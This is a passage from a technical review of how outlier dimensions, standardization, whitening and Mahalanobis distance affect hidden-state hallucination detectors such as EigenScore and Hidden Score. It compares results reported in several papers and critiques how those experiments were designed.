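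On the crowded models, removing the top ten principal components raised cosine similarity's correlation to 0.417 and eliminated 87% of the best alternative's advantage. Removing ten random directions reduced that advantage by only 10%, which suggests that the top components caused most of the gap. Parupudi notes that removing the top components also removes whatever else lies in those directions, so the experiment doesn't prove this conclusively. On the ten well-spread models, removing the top ten components lowered cosine similarity's correlation by 0.014, probably because those directions held useful information.

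A covariance-based score could also replace each coordinate with its rank. In a vector of 4,096 coordinates, a massive value would have rank 4,096 and the next largest 4,095. EigenScore's centring matrix would subtract the average rank from each vector, so the resulting matrix would contain rank correlations between answers, multiplied by a constant. This constant is very large, so the program would need to divide by it before adding the ridge term. Coordinates that are large in every answer would keep similar ranks, so some of the shared direction would remain. Parupudi tested only sentence similarity, so the benefit for hallucination scores is unknown.

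### Whether outlier dimensions carry useful information

The main objection to removing outlier dimensions is that the model may use them. Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, disabled two of them in every layer of BERT by setting 48 parameters out of 110 million to zero. Accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another fell from 84.5% to 58.4%. Disabling two random dimensions had no effect. In some layers, the size of the outlier values correlated strongly with how common the input token was in the training data.

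Current models have related dimensions in their last layers. In *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) looked for dimensions whose typical value ranks among the most extreme 1% in the layer. They found 4 to 38 in each of eight models, set them to zero, and measured how often the model still predicted the next token correctly.

| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
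|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% |
| Gemma-9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% |

Zeroing the same number of random dimensions changed accuracy by at most 0.1 points. In most of the models, the outlier dimensions make common words such as "the" and "in" more likely, and removing these dimensions makes the model predict a wider range of tokens. Puccetti and colleagues found the opposite in BERT, which predicted common words more often without its outlier dimensions. Macocco and colleagues suggest that the type of model and the definition of an outlier may explain the difference.

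The model needs its outlier dimensions while it runs, but deleting them from a stored copy of the hidden states doesn't affect it. If the deleted dimensions mainly reflect word frequency, the detector may even improve, because a text's mix of common and rare words is not in itself evidence that the text is false. But models may make more mistakes about rare names, in which case word frequency would help predict errors and deleting these dimensions could make the detector worse.

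Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, present more direct evidence that outlier dimensions carry information. They fine-tuned eight small models on five yes-or-no language tasks. For each fine-tuned model, they then tried to do the task with a single threshold on the coordinate with the highest variance.

| Model | Average score, full model | Average score, one coordinate |
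|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 81.9% | 79.7% |
| ALBERT | 85.4% | 80.1% |
| Pythia-410M | 84.7% | 75.0% |
| BERT | 83.6% | 69.4% |
| RoBERTa | 88.2% | 71.2% |

In GPT-2, a single coordinate performs nearly as well as the full model. This is not the case in BERT or RoBERTa, although on one task the BERT coordinate with the fifth-highest variance came within 0.6% of the full model. Deleting high-variance coordinates without checking them could therefore discard useful information.

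This is weaker evidence for keeping outlier dimensions in an unsupervised score, because fine-tuning had trained the models on the task, and labelled examples determined the threshold and which side of it meant "yes". Reversing the sign of a coordinate in every vector also leaves all the inner products in a Gram matrix unchanged, so a text with the value 10 at every token has the same Gram matrix as one with −10, if everything else is equal. Even if the sign of an outlier dimension perfectly separated true from false texts, EigenScore and Hidden Score would not reflect that difference.

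The objection applies most strongly to deleting dimensions or principal components. Standardization keeps every coordinate and changes only its weight, so it is the safer choice when nobody knows whether an outlier dimension is informative.

### Standardization in a supervised probe

Labels give supervised detectors a further safeguard. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) passes a source text, a question and a response through a separate language model and averages the response tokens' hidden states at a middle layer. It then standardizes the average with training-set statistics, keeps the top 512 principal components, and applies logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs a probability.

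They standardize because the classifier's training penalizes all large weights equally. A coordinate with high variance can affect the output through a small weight, so it largely escapes the penalty whether or not it is useful. Standardization puts all coordinates on the same footing, and training can then give an informative outlier dimension a large weight again. The complete calculation reduces to

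$$P(\text{hallucinated}) = \operatorname{sigmoid}(\tilde w \cdot h + \tilde b), \qquad \tilde w = S^{-1} W_{\text{PCA}}\, w$$

where $h$ is the averaged hidden state, $S$ is the diagonal matrix of standard deviations, $W_{\text{PCA}}$ contains the 512 components and $w$ the learned weights. EigenScore and Hidden Score have no equivalent of $w$, so the choice of scaling permanently sets each coordinate's influence.

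The probe also keeps the top components, whereas all-but-the-top removes them. Across four models, dropping the smaller components raised the AUROC from 0.786–0.851 to 0.879–0.894 by preventing the classifier from memorizing its 15,090 training examples. Tuning the penalty instead worked slightly better, at 0.886–0.900, so the discarded components were not harmful in themselves. Rathmayr and colleagues don't report results without standardization, so its effect is unknown.

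The probe's AUROC on the summarization part of RAGTruth was 0.770 to 0.838, while Raimondi and colleagues measured 0.52 to 0.55 for Hidden Score. The models and test texts differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the hidden states contain much more information about hallucination than Hidden Score extracts.

Even with standardization, the probe did worse on the final layer than on the middle layers, by 0.05 to 0.08. Late layers therefore don't recover on this task as they do on word similarity. Reference statistics also depend on how the program runs the model. When the numeric precision accidentally differed between training and testing, the AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.16.

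## Whitening with a reference covariance

Standardization gives every coordinate the same variance, but correlated coordinates can still form one dominant direction. Whitening also removes these correlations, using a linear map that gives a reference set of vectors zero mean and identity covariance, so the set varies equally in every direction. Most of the evidence that whitening helps comes from sentence similarity. There are fewer tests on language models' errors, and their results are mixed, partly because estimating a reliable covariance matrix for thousands of dimensions takes a great deal of reference text.

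### The algorithm

A program collects $N$ hidden states from reference text, computes their mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and factorizes the covariance as

$$\Sigma = U \Lambda U^\top$$

The columns $u_1, u_2, \dots$ of $U$ are the principal components, and the diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ contains the variance $\lambda_i$ along each of them, from largest to smallest. A new hidden state $x$ becomes a vector with the coordinates

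$$\tilde x_i = \frac{u_i \cdot (x - \mu)}{\sqrt{\lambda_i + \varepsilon}}, \qquad i = 1, \dots, k$$

The program subtracts the reference mean, rotates the result onto the principal components, and divides each component by roughly its standard deviation. The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero, and $k$ is the number of components the program keeps.

Suppose the reference covariance is

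$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

with a variance of 9 along $(1,1)$ and 1 along $(1,-1)$. One vector differs from the mean by $(3,3)$ and another by $(1,-1)$. The first difference is three times as long, but both have a length of 1.41 after whitening, because the reference text also varies three times as much in that direction. Standardization would divide every coordinate by $\sqrt 5$ and leave the first difference three times as long.

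Whitening affects EigenScore as standardization does, except that the equivalent ridge term is proportional to the reference variance along each principal component instead of along each coordinate. As with standardization, massive tokens should be in both the reference set and the score's matrix, or in neither.

### Mahalanobis distance

With all components and no $\varepsilon$, the squared length of a whitened vector is

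$$\lVert \tilde x \rVert^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{\big(u_i \cdot (x-\mu)\big)^2}{\lambda_i} = (x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)$$

The right-hand side is the squared Mahalanobis distance from $x$ to the reference mean, a standard measure of how unusual a vector is. Papers on uncertainty in language models often omit the square root. In the example, both vectors have a squared distance of 2. The average squared distance over the reference set is exactly $d$.

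The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) lists both Mahalanobis distance and EigenScore as methods based on internal states. Mahalanobis distance compares a single vector with reference data, while EigenScore compares several answers with each other. Mahalanobis distance could therefore in principle detect an error that the model repeats in all ten answers, which EigenScore can't do. But it could also flag a correct answer on a topic that the reference text doesn't cover.

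### Whitening sentence embeddings

Two papers released a week apart in spring 2021 made whitening popular for language models. Both averaged a model's token vectors from the first and last layers into one embedding per sentence, then measured how well the cosine similarity of sentence pairs matched human ratings on seven datasets.

Su, Cao and colleagues (2021) called their method BERT-whitening in *Whitening Sentence Representations for Better Semantics and Faster Retrieval*. Whitening with a mean and covariance estimated from a separate collection of sentences raised BERT-base's average rank correlation with the ratings (multiplied by 100) from 63.7 to 67.6. Estimating them from the evaluation datasets, including the test sentences but not their ratings, raised it to 69.2. Keeping only 256 of the 768 components gave slightly higher averages, 67.7 and 69.9. The gain was smaller, from 75.0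 to 76.8, for a version of BERT already trained on labelled sentence pairs.

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *WhiteningBERT*, tested four encoders. SICK, one of the seven datasets, contains sentence pairs rated for relatedness.

| Encoder | Average, unwhitened | Average, whitened | SICK, unwhitened | SICK, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 62.97 | 67.76 | 63.75 | 60.28 |
| RoBERTa-base | 59.53 | 67.72 | 60.75 | 59.56 |
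| DistilBERT | 64.12 | 68.30 | 63.84 | 58.31 |
| LaBSE | 71.56 | 71.71 | 68.36 | 63.27 |

The gain almost disappears for LaBSE, which was trained to place translations of the same sentence close together. Whitening lowered the SICK correlation for all four encoders, although Huang and colleagues write that it consistently improves performance. Both versions of BERT-whitening also lowered the SICK correlation for BERT-base, though by only 0.15 points with the separate collection. The original variances therefore sometimes contain useful information about which directions matter.

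Later work used whitening for other purposes. *Whitening-based Contrastive Learning of Sentence Embeddings* (2023) made it part of an encoder's training, and *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) used it to choose training examples.

### Why the reference data must be separate

Estimating the transform from the test sentences worked for sentence similarity because the datasets contain many sentences and each similarity involves only two. But whitening each set of answers with its own covariance would remove the signal from a covariance-based score.

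If the set has more vectors than dimensions, this is obvious, because its covariance becomes the identity matrix and the log-determinant is always 0. With ten answers in thousands of dimensions, the program can divide only by the nonzero eigenvalues. Let $K$ be the number of answers, and suppose that their embeddings are linearly independent. The Gram matrix after whitening is then

$$\tilde G = K I - \mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$$

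where $\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$ is a matrix of ones. Every diagonal entry is $K-1$ and every other entry is $-1$, so any two of ten answers have a cosine similarity of −1/9. Ten paraphrases of one fact and ten contradictory claims give the same matrix.

If the answers have only $c$ different wordings, $c-1$ eigenvalues equal $K$ and the rest are zero. Matrix entropy is then $\log(c-1)$. EigenScore, without its own centring matrix, rises by 0.4 in base-10 units for each additional wording, regardless of its meaning, so the score would only count distinct wordings.

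Whitening the hidden states of one text's tokens with their own uncentred second moments turns the Gram matrix into $m$ times the identity, where $m$ is the number of tokens. Hidden Score then equals $\log m$, so it depends only on the text's length.

### Too few reference vectors

A covariance matrix estimated from $N$ vectors has at most $N-1$ nonzero eigenvalues. With 1,000 reference vectors in LLaMA2-7B's 4,096 dimensions, at least 3,097 eigenvalues are zero, so the matrix has no inverse. With an $\varepsilon$ of 0.00001, whitening would magnify any difference in the directions with zero eigenvalues by a factor of 316, only because the reference vectors happened not to vary there.

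Having more vectors than dimensions improves the covariance estimate less than one might expect. If every direction has a true variance of 1, the Marchenko–Pastur law gives the range of the estimated variances.

| Reference vectors per dimension | Smallest estimated variance | Largest estimated variance | Greatest magnification by whitening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.09 | 2.91 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 1.73 | 1.5 |
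| 100 | 0.81 | 1.21 | 1.1 |

The correct magnification is 1 in every direction, so any deviation from 1 is noise. This noise distorts distances most for new text. If the reference set has two independent Gaussian vectors per dimension, the average squared Mahalanobis distance is $d$ for the reference vectors but about $2d$ for new vectors from the same source. A threshold chosen on the reference set would therefore flag most new text. Tokens from the same passage also resemble each other, so 10,000 tokens from a few documents provide less information than 10,000 independent vectors.

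There are two common remedies. Truncation keeps only the top $k$ components, whose variances are easier to estimate. Shrinkage keeps all of them but moves the estimated variances towards their average $s^2$:

$$\Sigma_\gamma = (1-\gamma)\,\Sigma + \gamma s^2 I$$

A direction with an estimated variance of zero then has a variance of $\gamma s^2$. The Ledoit–Wolf method calculates a suitable $\gamma$ from the data.

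*Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) tested shrinkage with 768-dimensional embeddings on a related problem, recognizing user requests that belong to none of the known categories. With five examples per category, the corrected covariances outperformed the plain estimate on all the datasets. The plain estimate was competitive with 1,500 examples in total, about two per dimension.

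Massive activations can undermine shrinkage. If one reference token in 100 has massive values with a combined norm of 2,970, these tokens add about 21 to the average variance over 4,096 dimensions. With a $\gamma$ of 0.1, shrinkage then adds about 2.1 to every variance, including ordinary ones of about 0.25. Directions with variances of 0.25 and 1 end up at about 2.4 and 3.0, so whitening barely corrects the difference between them. Leaving massive tokens out of both sets is therefore safer when using shrinkage.

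Truncation made a large difference in *Training-Free Policy Violation Detection via Activation-Space Whitening in LLMs* (Rachmil, Shapira and colleagues, 2025). The method detects dialogues that break an organization's written rules. It whitens last-token hidden states separately for each category of rules, using statistics from at most 80 compliant examples, and measures the length of each whitened vector.

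The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of violations a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. The nearest-neighbour method compares a hidden state with individual reference examples and doesn't use a covariance matrix.

| Score | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Whitened length, top 15 components | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 67.2% | 65.8% |
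| Nearest neighbours | 78.5% | 66.2% |

Without truncation, the whitened length would equal the Mahalanobis distance, so most of the gap between the first two rows probably comes from discarding poorly estimated components. The exact cutoff mattered little. With Llama-3.1-8B, keeping between 10 and 50 components gave F1 scores of 72.4% to 76.7%.

### Korun's experiment on GPT-2

*Whitening Reveals Cluster Commitment as the Geometric Separator of Hallucination Types* (Korun, 2026) applies whitening directly to hallucinations. It tests a theory that distinguishes three kinds of failure by where hidden states lie relative to clusters of similar meanings. A separate set of prompts provokes each kind.

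| Failure | What the theory predicts | Example prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Centre drift | The context is weak and the text settles in no cluster | "According to" |
| Wrong cluster | The text settles on a coherent but wrong meaning | "The seal was broken on the" |
| Coverage gap | The text fits no cluster | "The xenoplasmic refractometry of late-Holocene" |

Korun used GPT-2-small, which has 124 million parameters and 768 dimensions. To build the reference set, Korun had the model continue 40 prompts on varied subjects by up to 60 tokens each, which produced about 2,400 last-layer hidden states. Korun whitened these using the top 256 components and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.00001, then sorted them into 40 clusters. In the main test, the model continued 30 prompts of each kind, and Korun repeated this with 20 random seeds.

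Before whitening, a hidden state's highest cosine similarity to any cluster centre was about 0.993, and the conditions differed only in the fourth decimal place. The first 16 principal components contained 98% of the variance, which fits Timkey and van Schijndel's finding that a few coordinates in GPT-2's final layer have exceptionally high variance. After whitening, those 16 components account for only 6% of the squared length of an average reference vector, while components 129 to 256, which contained 0.4% of the original variance, account for half.

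After whitening, the highest similarity averaged 0.180 for wrong-cluster prompts, 0.172 for centre drift and 0.168 for coverage gaps, which is the order the theory predicts. The next table shows how many seeds gave a significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons. It also gives the median effect size, a rank correlation $r$, converted to an AUROC with the formula $(1+|r|)/2$.

| Comparison of highest similarity | Significant seeds | Equivalent AUROC |
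|---|---|---|
| Wrong cluster and coverage gap | 8 of 20 | 0.66 |
| Wrong cluster and centre drift | 3 of 20 | 0.61 |
| Centre drift and coverage gap | 1 of 20 | 0.58 |

The first difference had the same sign in all 20 runs but was modest. The similarities are also low. The highest of 40 cosine similarities between random directions in 256 dimensions would average about 0.135, so the whitened hidden states align with the clusters only slightly better than chance.

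A second measurement, membership entropy (unrelated to matrix entropy), shows how evenly a hidden state's similarities spread over the 40 clusters. It seemed to give the best result of all with the original 15 prompts per condition, but that result disappeared when Korun added 15 more varied prompts to each condition.

| Test of membership entropy | Significant seeds, 15 prompts | Significant seeds, 30 prompts |
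|---|---|---|
| Any difference among the three, uncorrected | 18 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Centre drift and coverage gap | 13 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Wrong cluster and coverage gap | 6 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

With 15 prompts, the two pairwise effects corresponded to AUROCs of about 0.78 and 0.74, and both had the same sign in every run. The repeated runs couldn't reveal the error because they used the same prompts and changed only the random sampling. Korun traced the false effect to the first 16 components, where the original prompts happened to differ.

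The highest-similarity result has the same weakness. It comes from one set of 30 prompts per condition, half of them from the original set, and it is weaker than the entropy effect was before the new prompts. Agreement across 20 seeds is therefore weak evidence that the result would hold on another 30 prompts.

Whitening also removed a difference in the length of the raw hidden states. Before whitening, the average length was 244.7 for centre drift, 243.2 for wrong-cluster prompts and 238.0 for coverage gaps. Coverage gaps differed significantly from each of the other two in 4 of 20 seeds after correction, and the difference had the same sign in nearly every run. After whitening, only 5% to 10% of the tests on length were significant, about what chance would produce.

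Korun attributes this to whitening, which gives every direction equal variance. The whitened length is a Mahalanobis distance over 256 components, so a difference in one or two large components has little influence on it. Korun recommends keeping the raw length as a second measurement. A detector that uses only whitened vectors could lose a useful signal in the same way.

### Whether whitening is necessary

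Korun concludes that whitening is "a necessary preprocessing step" for geometric hallucination detection in hidden states. The experiment doesn't establish this, because Korun reports no test of the highest similarity before whitening on the same 30 prompts. Whitening may have improved the separation, left it unchanged or made it worse. Raw similarities near 0.993 are inconvenient to read, but AUROC depends only on their order, and 32-bit numbers can represent differences in the fourth decimal place.

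The experiment also does not compare whitening with simpler remedies. Subtracting the reference mean would remove the shared direction, and standardization or removing the top components might correct the remaining distortion. Even without preprocessing, raw length partly separates coverage gaps from the other two conditions.

A larger problem is that the labels describe the prompts, and nobody checked whether each continuation was false. GPT-2 can continue "According to" with a true sentence. Coverage-gap prompts contain strange vocabulary, which could affect hidden states even when the model invents nothing. There is also no group of correct answers, so the AUROCs above measure how well the score separates two kinds of prompt, not false answers from true ones.

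GPT-2-small is much smaller than the models in the EigenScore and Hidden Score experiments. Korun predicts that the difference between wrong-cluster and centre-drift prompts will grow with model size, but doesn't test this prediction. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, 2,400 reference vectors would no longer be enough to estimate the full covariance matrix, so the result would depend more on truncation.

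### Mahalanobis scores on larger models

*Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2025) tests Mahalanobis distance on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. It reports the prediction–rejection ratio, which measures how much the average quality of the remaining answers improves when a user discards the most suspect ones first. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores 0.

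The simplest version averages each answer's token vectors and computes one distance. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (2024) also defines two variants. All three had ratios close to or below zero on most of the eleven datasets. The first variant, relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts the distance to a large general-purpose text collection, which cancels directions where the two reference sets have similar statistics. The second, robust density estimation, reduces the number of dimensions and uses a covariance estimate that gives outliers little influence. Rare massive tokens would probably have little effect on this estimate, so their distances would be very large.

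Computing a distance for every token and averaging the distances worked better, particularly in the middle layers. When Vazhentsev and colleagues limited the reference data to tokens from answers that met a quality threshold, the ratio rose by 0.2 to 0.3 on two datasets. This requires labelled answers, so the method is no longer fully unsupervised.

Their strongest versions train a linear regression on the token-level distances from all layers. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B with the relative distance, alone and combined with the probability the model assigned to its answer. EigenScore used five sampled answers instead of ten.

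| Dataset | EigenScore | Answer probability | Trained Mahalanobis score | Mahalanobis with probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.619 | 0.687 | 0.394 | 0.702 |
| CoQA | 0.402 | 0.450 | 0.324 | 0.419 |
| SciQ | 0.373 | 0.582 | 0.542 | 0.542 |
| GSM8K | 0.430 | 0.380 | 0.606 | 0.642 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.023 | 0.277 | 0.251 | 0.353 |
| MMLU | 0.196 | 0.405 | 0.504 | 0.816 |

Although it is trained on labels, the Mahalanobis score does worse than EigenScore on TriviaQA and CoQA, two of the datasets on which Chen and colleagues tested EigenScore. It does much better than EigenScore on mathematics (GSM8K) and multiple-choice questions (MMLU). Some of this advantage depends on training data from the same dataset. When the regression was fitted on other datasets, the combined score's result on TruthfulQA fell from 0.353 to 0.122, below that of answer probability alone.

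In a separate test on individual claims by Mistral 7B, the trained Mahalanobis score detected false claims with an AUROC of 0.647. The probability of the claim scored 0.620, and a stronger probability-based method scored 0.716.

A broader comparison, *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026), is less favourable. It ranks 46 scores on four datasets and three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Mahalanobis distance and its relative version were each among the five worst in 10 of the 12 dataset-model combinations, and robust density estimation was in 7. Agnimo and colleagues suggest that a hallucinated answer needn't be unusual, since the model generates it the same way as any other.

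Too little reference data may also contribute. The experiments used 1,000 training queries per dataset, so if each query supplied one averaged vector, the covariance matrix would have been singular in all three models. Robust density estimation, which reduces the number of dimensions first, did somewhat better but still poorly, so a shortage of data can't be the whole explanation.

Neither study's main results include the ordinary Euclidean distance from the same reference mean, a comparison that would show what the covariance matrix adds. Rachmil and colleagues made the closest comparison, in which truncated whitening beat nearest neighbours by 3.7 points on Qwen2.5-7B and 8.1 on Llama-3.1-8B. But the two methods differ in more than whitening, and the task was to detect violations of an organization's rules, which is different from detecting false statements. One of the twelve rule categories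 concerns "product hallucination", with an F1 score of 94%, but it makes up only 3.6% of the test set and has no result without whitening.

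## How far detection results depend on preprocessing

To measure how a preprocessing step affects a hallucination score, an experiment has to keep everything else fixed: the model, the answers, their labels, the layer and the tokens in the matrix. If the step removes massive tokens, it should remove only those tokens from the matrix. The table shows how well the closest published comparisons meet this requirement.

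| Comparison | What else differs | What the score has to separate |
|---|---|---|
| EigenScore with and without clipping | The sampled answers | True and false answers |
| D-Score and Hidden Score | The eigenvalue summary, the number of tuned settings, probably some of the texts | True and false passages |
| Hidden Score with and without perturbation normalization | Extra runs on altered copies of each response | True and false templated answers |
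| Raw and whitened vector length in GPT-2 | Nothing | Three kinds of prompt |
| Trained probe with and without the smaller principal components | Nothing | Supported and unsupported responses, using labels |
| Cosine similarity before and after standardization or component removal | Nothing | Similar and dissimilar words or sentences |

No comparison that changes only the preprocessing uses EigenScore or Hidden Score. The closest one uses a trained probe, but the probe's classifier can reweight the coordinates after preprocessing. The clipping experiment does use EigenScore, but clipping also changes the model's answers, so the gain of about one point is weak evidence about the covariance matrix.

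### Perturbation normalization

Yeats and colleagues report a far larger gain, 40 points, from normalizing Hidden Score. They wrote 550 questions with numerical answers: 400 ask for the product of two numbers between 40 and 59, 70 ask for the date of a historical event, and 80 ask how many times a word occurs in a list, where the answer is between 3 and 12. Each response follows a template, such as "The answer to 'What is 46 × 53?' is 2438," and they made false responses by changing the number. They ran this text through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and recorded the hidden states, so the model did not generate the errors itself.

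The smallest errors were off by 1 to 9 in multiplication, 1 to 5 years in history and 1 in counting. The largest were off by 100 to 999 in multiplication, 21 to 50 years in history and 3 in counting. The table gives the AUROCs before normalization.

| Subject | Hidden Score, mildest errors | Hidden Score, largest errors | Matrix entropy, mildest errors | Matrix entropy, largest errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
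| Multiplication | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| History | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Counting | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| All three mixed | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.56 |

Each figure is for the best of 32 layers, chosen on the same data used to score it, which inflates the weak results most. The mixed set has 225 questions. With one true and one false response per question, an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.027, so a best-layer result of 0.56 is hardly better than chance.

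Mixing the subjects hurts because Hidden Score differs more between multiplication, history and counting than between true and false responses. Perturbation normalization therefore compares each response with altered copies of itself. The program finds the answer in the text and makes six copies in which the number is higher or lower by 1, 2 or 5. It computes the score $f$ for the hidden states of the original, $H$, and of each copy, $H^1$ to $H^6$. If $\mu$ is the average score of the copies, the normalized score is

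$$f^*(H) = \frac{f(H)-\mu}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{6}\sum_{i=1}^{6}\big(f(H^i)-\mu\big)^2}}$$

A value of −3 means that the response scores three standard deviations below its copies. A correct response should score lower than its copies, which are all wrong, but there is no reason to expect this of a wrong response. On the mixed set with the mildest errors, the AUROC at layer 30 rose from 0.56 to 0.96 for Hidden Score and from 0.55 to 0.96 for matrix entropy.

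Most of the gain from normalization probably comes from removing differences between questions on the same subject, such as the length of the list in a counting question. Yeats and colleagues present the method as a remedy for differences between subjects. If it only put the three subjects on the same scale, Hidden Score's AUROC on the mixed set should be about 0.68, the weighted average of the single-subject results, which leaves 28 points of the gain unexplained.

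The altered copies also often include the right answer. In counting, the mildest errors are always off by 1, so one of the copies always corrects them. If the errors are evenly distributed, a copy gives the right answer for about three fifths of the history questions and a third of the multiplication questions, or roughly two thirds of the mixed set. This makes the task easier than checking a name or a claim for which the alternatives are unlikely to include the truth, though it doesn't leak the labels, because the program isn't told which copy is right. Plots in the paper show that larger errors also separate well in the late layers, but the figure of 0.96 applies only to the mildest errors.

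The gain doesn't show that outlier dimensions or massive activations caused the original failure, because the method normalizes the score and leaves the hidden states unchanged. The copies share the prompt, nearly all of the wording and the massive activation at the first token, so subtracting their average score removes the influence of all of these together.

Yeats and colleagues suggest that the scale of the hidden states contributes, because both scores vary much more on counting than on multiplication. A uniform change of scale can't explain this for matrix entropy, which doesn't depend on scale. Growth in the ordinary tokens' hidden states relative to the first token's could explain it. The counting questions themselves could too, because a list with 3 to 12 copies of a word produces a varying number of nearly parallel vectors. Recomputing the unnormalized scores on the 225 mixed questions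 without the first token would help separate these explanations and would take almost no work.

Another useful control would be the probability the model assigns to the answer, normalized in the same way. Layer 30 is close to the output, where the hidden states largely determine the next token. The normalized Hidden Score may therefore detect that the model gave a different number a higher probability, which the answer's probability would show more directly.

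The method needs seven runs of the model per answer instead of one. It also needs a set of plausible alternatives and a way to find the answer in the text, for which Yeats and colleagues suggest a second language model. Both steps are easy when the answer is a number. A long passage with many claims would need separate alternatives for each claim.

### Labels, layers and sampling in the EigenScore experiments

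The next table shows Chen and colleagues' results for LLaMA-7B on CoQA, which give a sense of how large a preprocessing effect would have to be to stand out. In the rows based on similarity, an answer counts as correct if the cosine similarity between its sentence embedding and the reference answer's is above the threshold.

| Rule for a correct answer | EigenScore | Lexical similarity | Difference in points |
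|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity above 0.7 | 0.759 | 0.728 | 3.1 |
| Similarity above 0.8 | 0.772 | 0.739 | 3.3 |
| Similarity above 0.9 | 0.804 | 0.748 | 5.6 |
| ROUGE-L above 0.3 | 0.764 | 0.758 | 0.6 |
| ROUGE-L above 0.5 | 0.808 | 0.778 | 3.0 |
| ROUGE-L above 0.7 | 0.835 | 0.793 | 4.2 |
| Exact match | 0.830 | 0.761 | 6.9 |

Raising the similarity threshold for labelling from 0.7 to 0.9 increases EigenScore's AUROC by 4.5 points, about four times the gain from clipping on the same dataset. EigenScore's lead over lexical similarity also varies from 0.6 to 6.9 points depending on the labelling rule. Changing the preprocessing and the labels together could therefore produce almost any effect of a few points.

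In a second comparison in the same paper, EigenScore has an AUROC of 0.712 for LLaMA-7B on CoQA, 9.2 points below the main result. For this comparison, Chen and colleagues followed an earlier study's set-up and sampled five answers from the LLaMA models instead of ten. The smaller sample can't explain the whole drop, because they sampled ten answers from OPT-6.7B in both comparisons and its AUROC with similarity labels still fell from 0.765 to 0.719. With ROUGE-L labels, OPT-6.7B's AUROC was 0.775 both times, so the similarity labels may have changed.

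The choice of layer and token also matters, but Chen and colleagues' experiment doesn't fully separate the two. They recommend the last token at layer 17 over an average of all the answer's tokens. However, the average in their plot comes from the last layer, where EigenScore does worse anyway. Some of the advantage they attribute to the last token could therefore come from the layer.

### Independent re-evaluations

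Two studies from 2025 tested EigenScore on newer models with settings close to the original ones. Chatterjee and colleagues used the original labelling rules and selections from SQuAD, Natural Questions and TriviaQA, but sampled five answers per question. Cheng and colleagues sampled 15 and took the embeddings from layer 17. Both papers give the formula with the original centring matrix and ridge term but no value for $\alpha$. Neither paper includes clipping in its description of the score, so both studies probably left it out.

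The table compares the original results for LLaMA-7B with those that Chatterjee and colleagues report for three other models. Each cell gives the AUROC for EigenScore, then for lexical similarity, both measured against similarity labels.

| Dataset | LLaMA-7B, original | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 0.815, 0.749 | 0.666, 0.640 | 0.653, 0.646 | 0.734, 0.671 |
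| Natural Questions | 0.765, 0.738 | 0.644, 0.652 | 0.683, 0.660 | 0.733, 0.568 |
| TriviaQA | 0.827, 0.826 | 0.811, 0.771 | 0.761, 0.797 | 0.714, 0.630 |

EigenScore is below its original result in all nine cases, by 9.1 points on average. Lexical similarity is also lower in all nine, by 10.0 points. Lexical similarity uses only the text of the answers, so massive activations and the lack of clipping at the scoring stage can't have affected it. Most of EigenScore's decline therefore seems to come from the models, the answers or the smaller number of samples.

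An effect of preprocessing is slightly more plausible for the two Llama models, where EigenScore fell by 9.9 points and lexical similarity by 7.7. The difference of about two points could come from leaving out clipping, from larger or more frequent massive activations, or from chance.

Another possible cause is how the answers end. Chatterjee and colleagues print an example in which Llama-3-8B answers a question correctly and then writes out the question again. If this also happens in the sampled answers, the last token belongs to the repeated text and summarizes the answer poorly. The repeated words would also make different answers look more alike, which would make lexical similarity less reliable. Cutting each answer at its first line break before taking the embedding would fix this, but it would also change which tokens have massive activations.

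The results from Cheng and colleagues show a similar pattern. Of the four datasets in the main EigenScore experiments, they used only TriviaQA. The averages below cover four models, prompted without any instruction to reason step by step, and two ways of labelling the answers.

| Score on TriviaQA | Original, LLaMA-7B | Average in the re-evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| EigenScore | 0.828 | 0.653 |
| Perplexity | 0.836 | 0.667 |

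Both scores lost about 17 points. Perplexity doesn't use a covariance matrix, so a cause that isn't specific to EigenScore could again explain the decline. The study also used a somewhat different selection of TriviaQA questions and different labelling rules.

Mistral-7B has massive activations at delimiters, so it is more exposed than most models to having them at the end of some answers. Across three question-answering datasets, EigenScore's average AUROC was lower for Mistral-7B (0.610) than for Llama-3.1-8B (0.686), but perplexity's AUROC was lower by almost the same amount (0.641 compared with 0.713). The comparison is therefore not evidence that massive activations at the end of answers hurt EigenScore.

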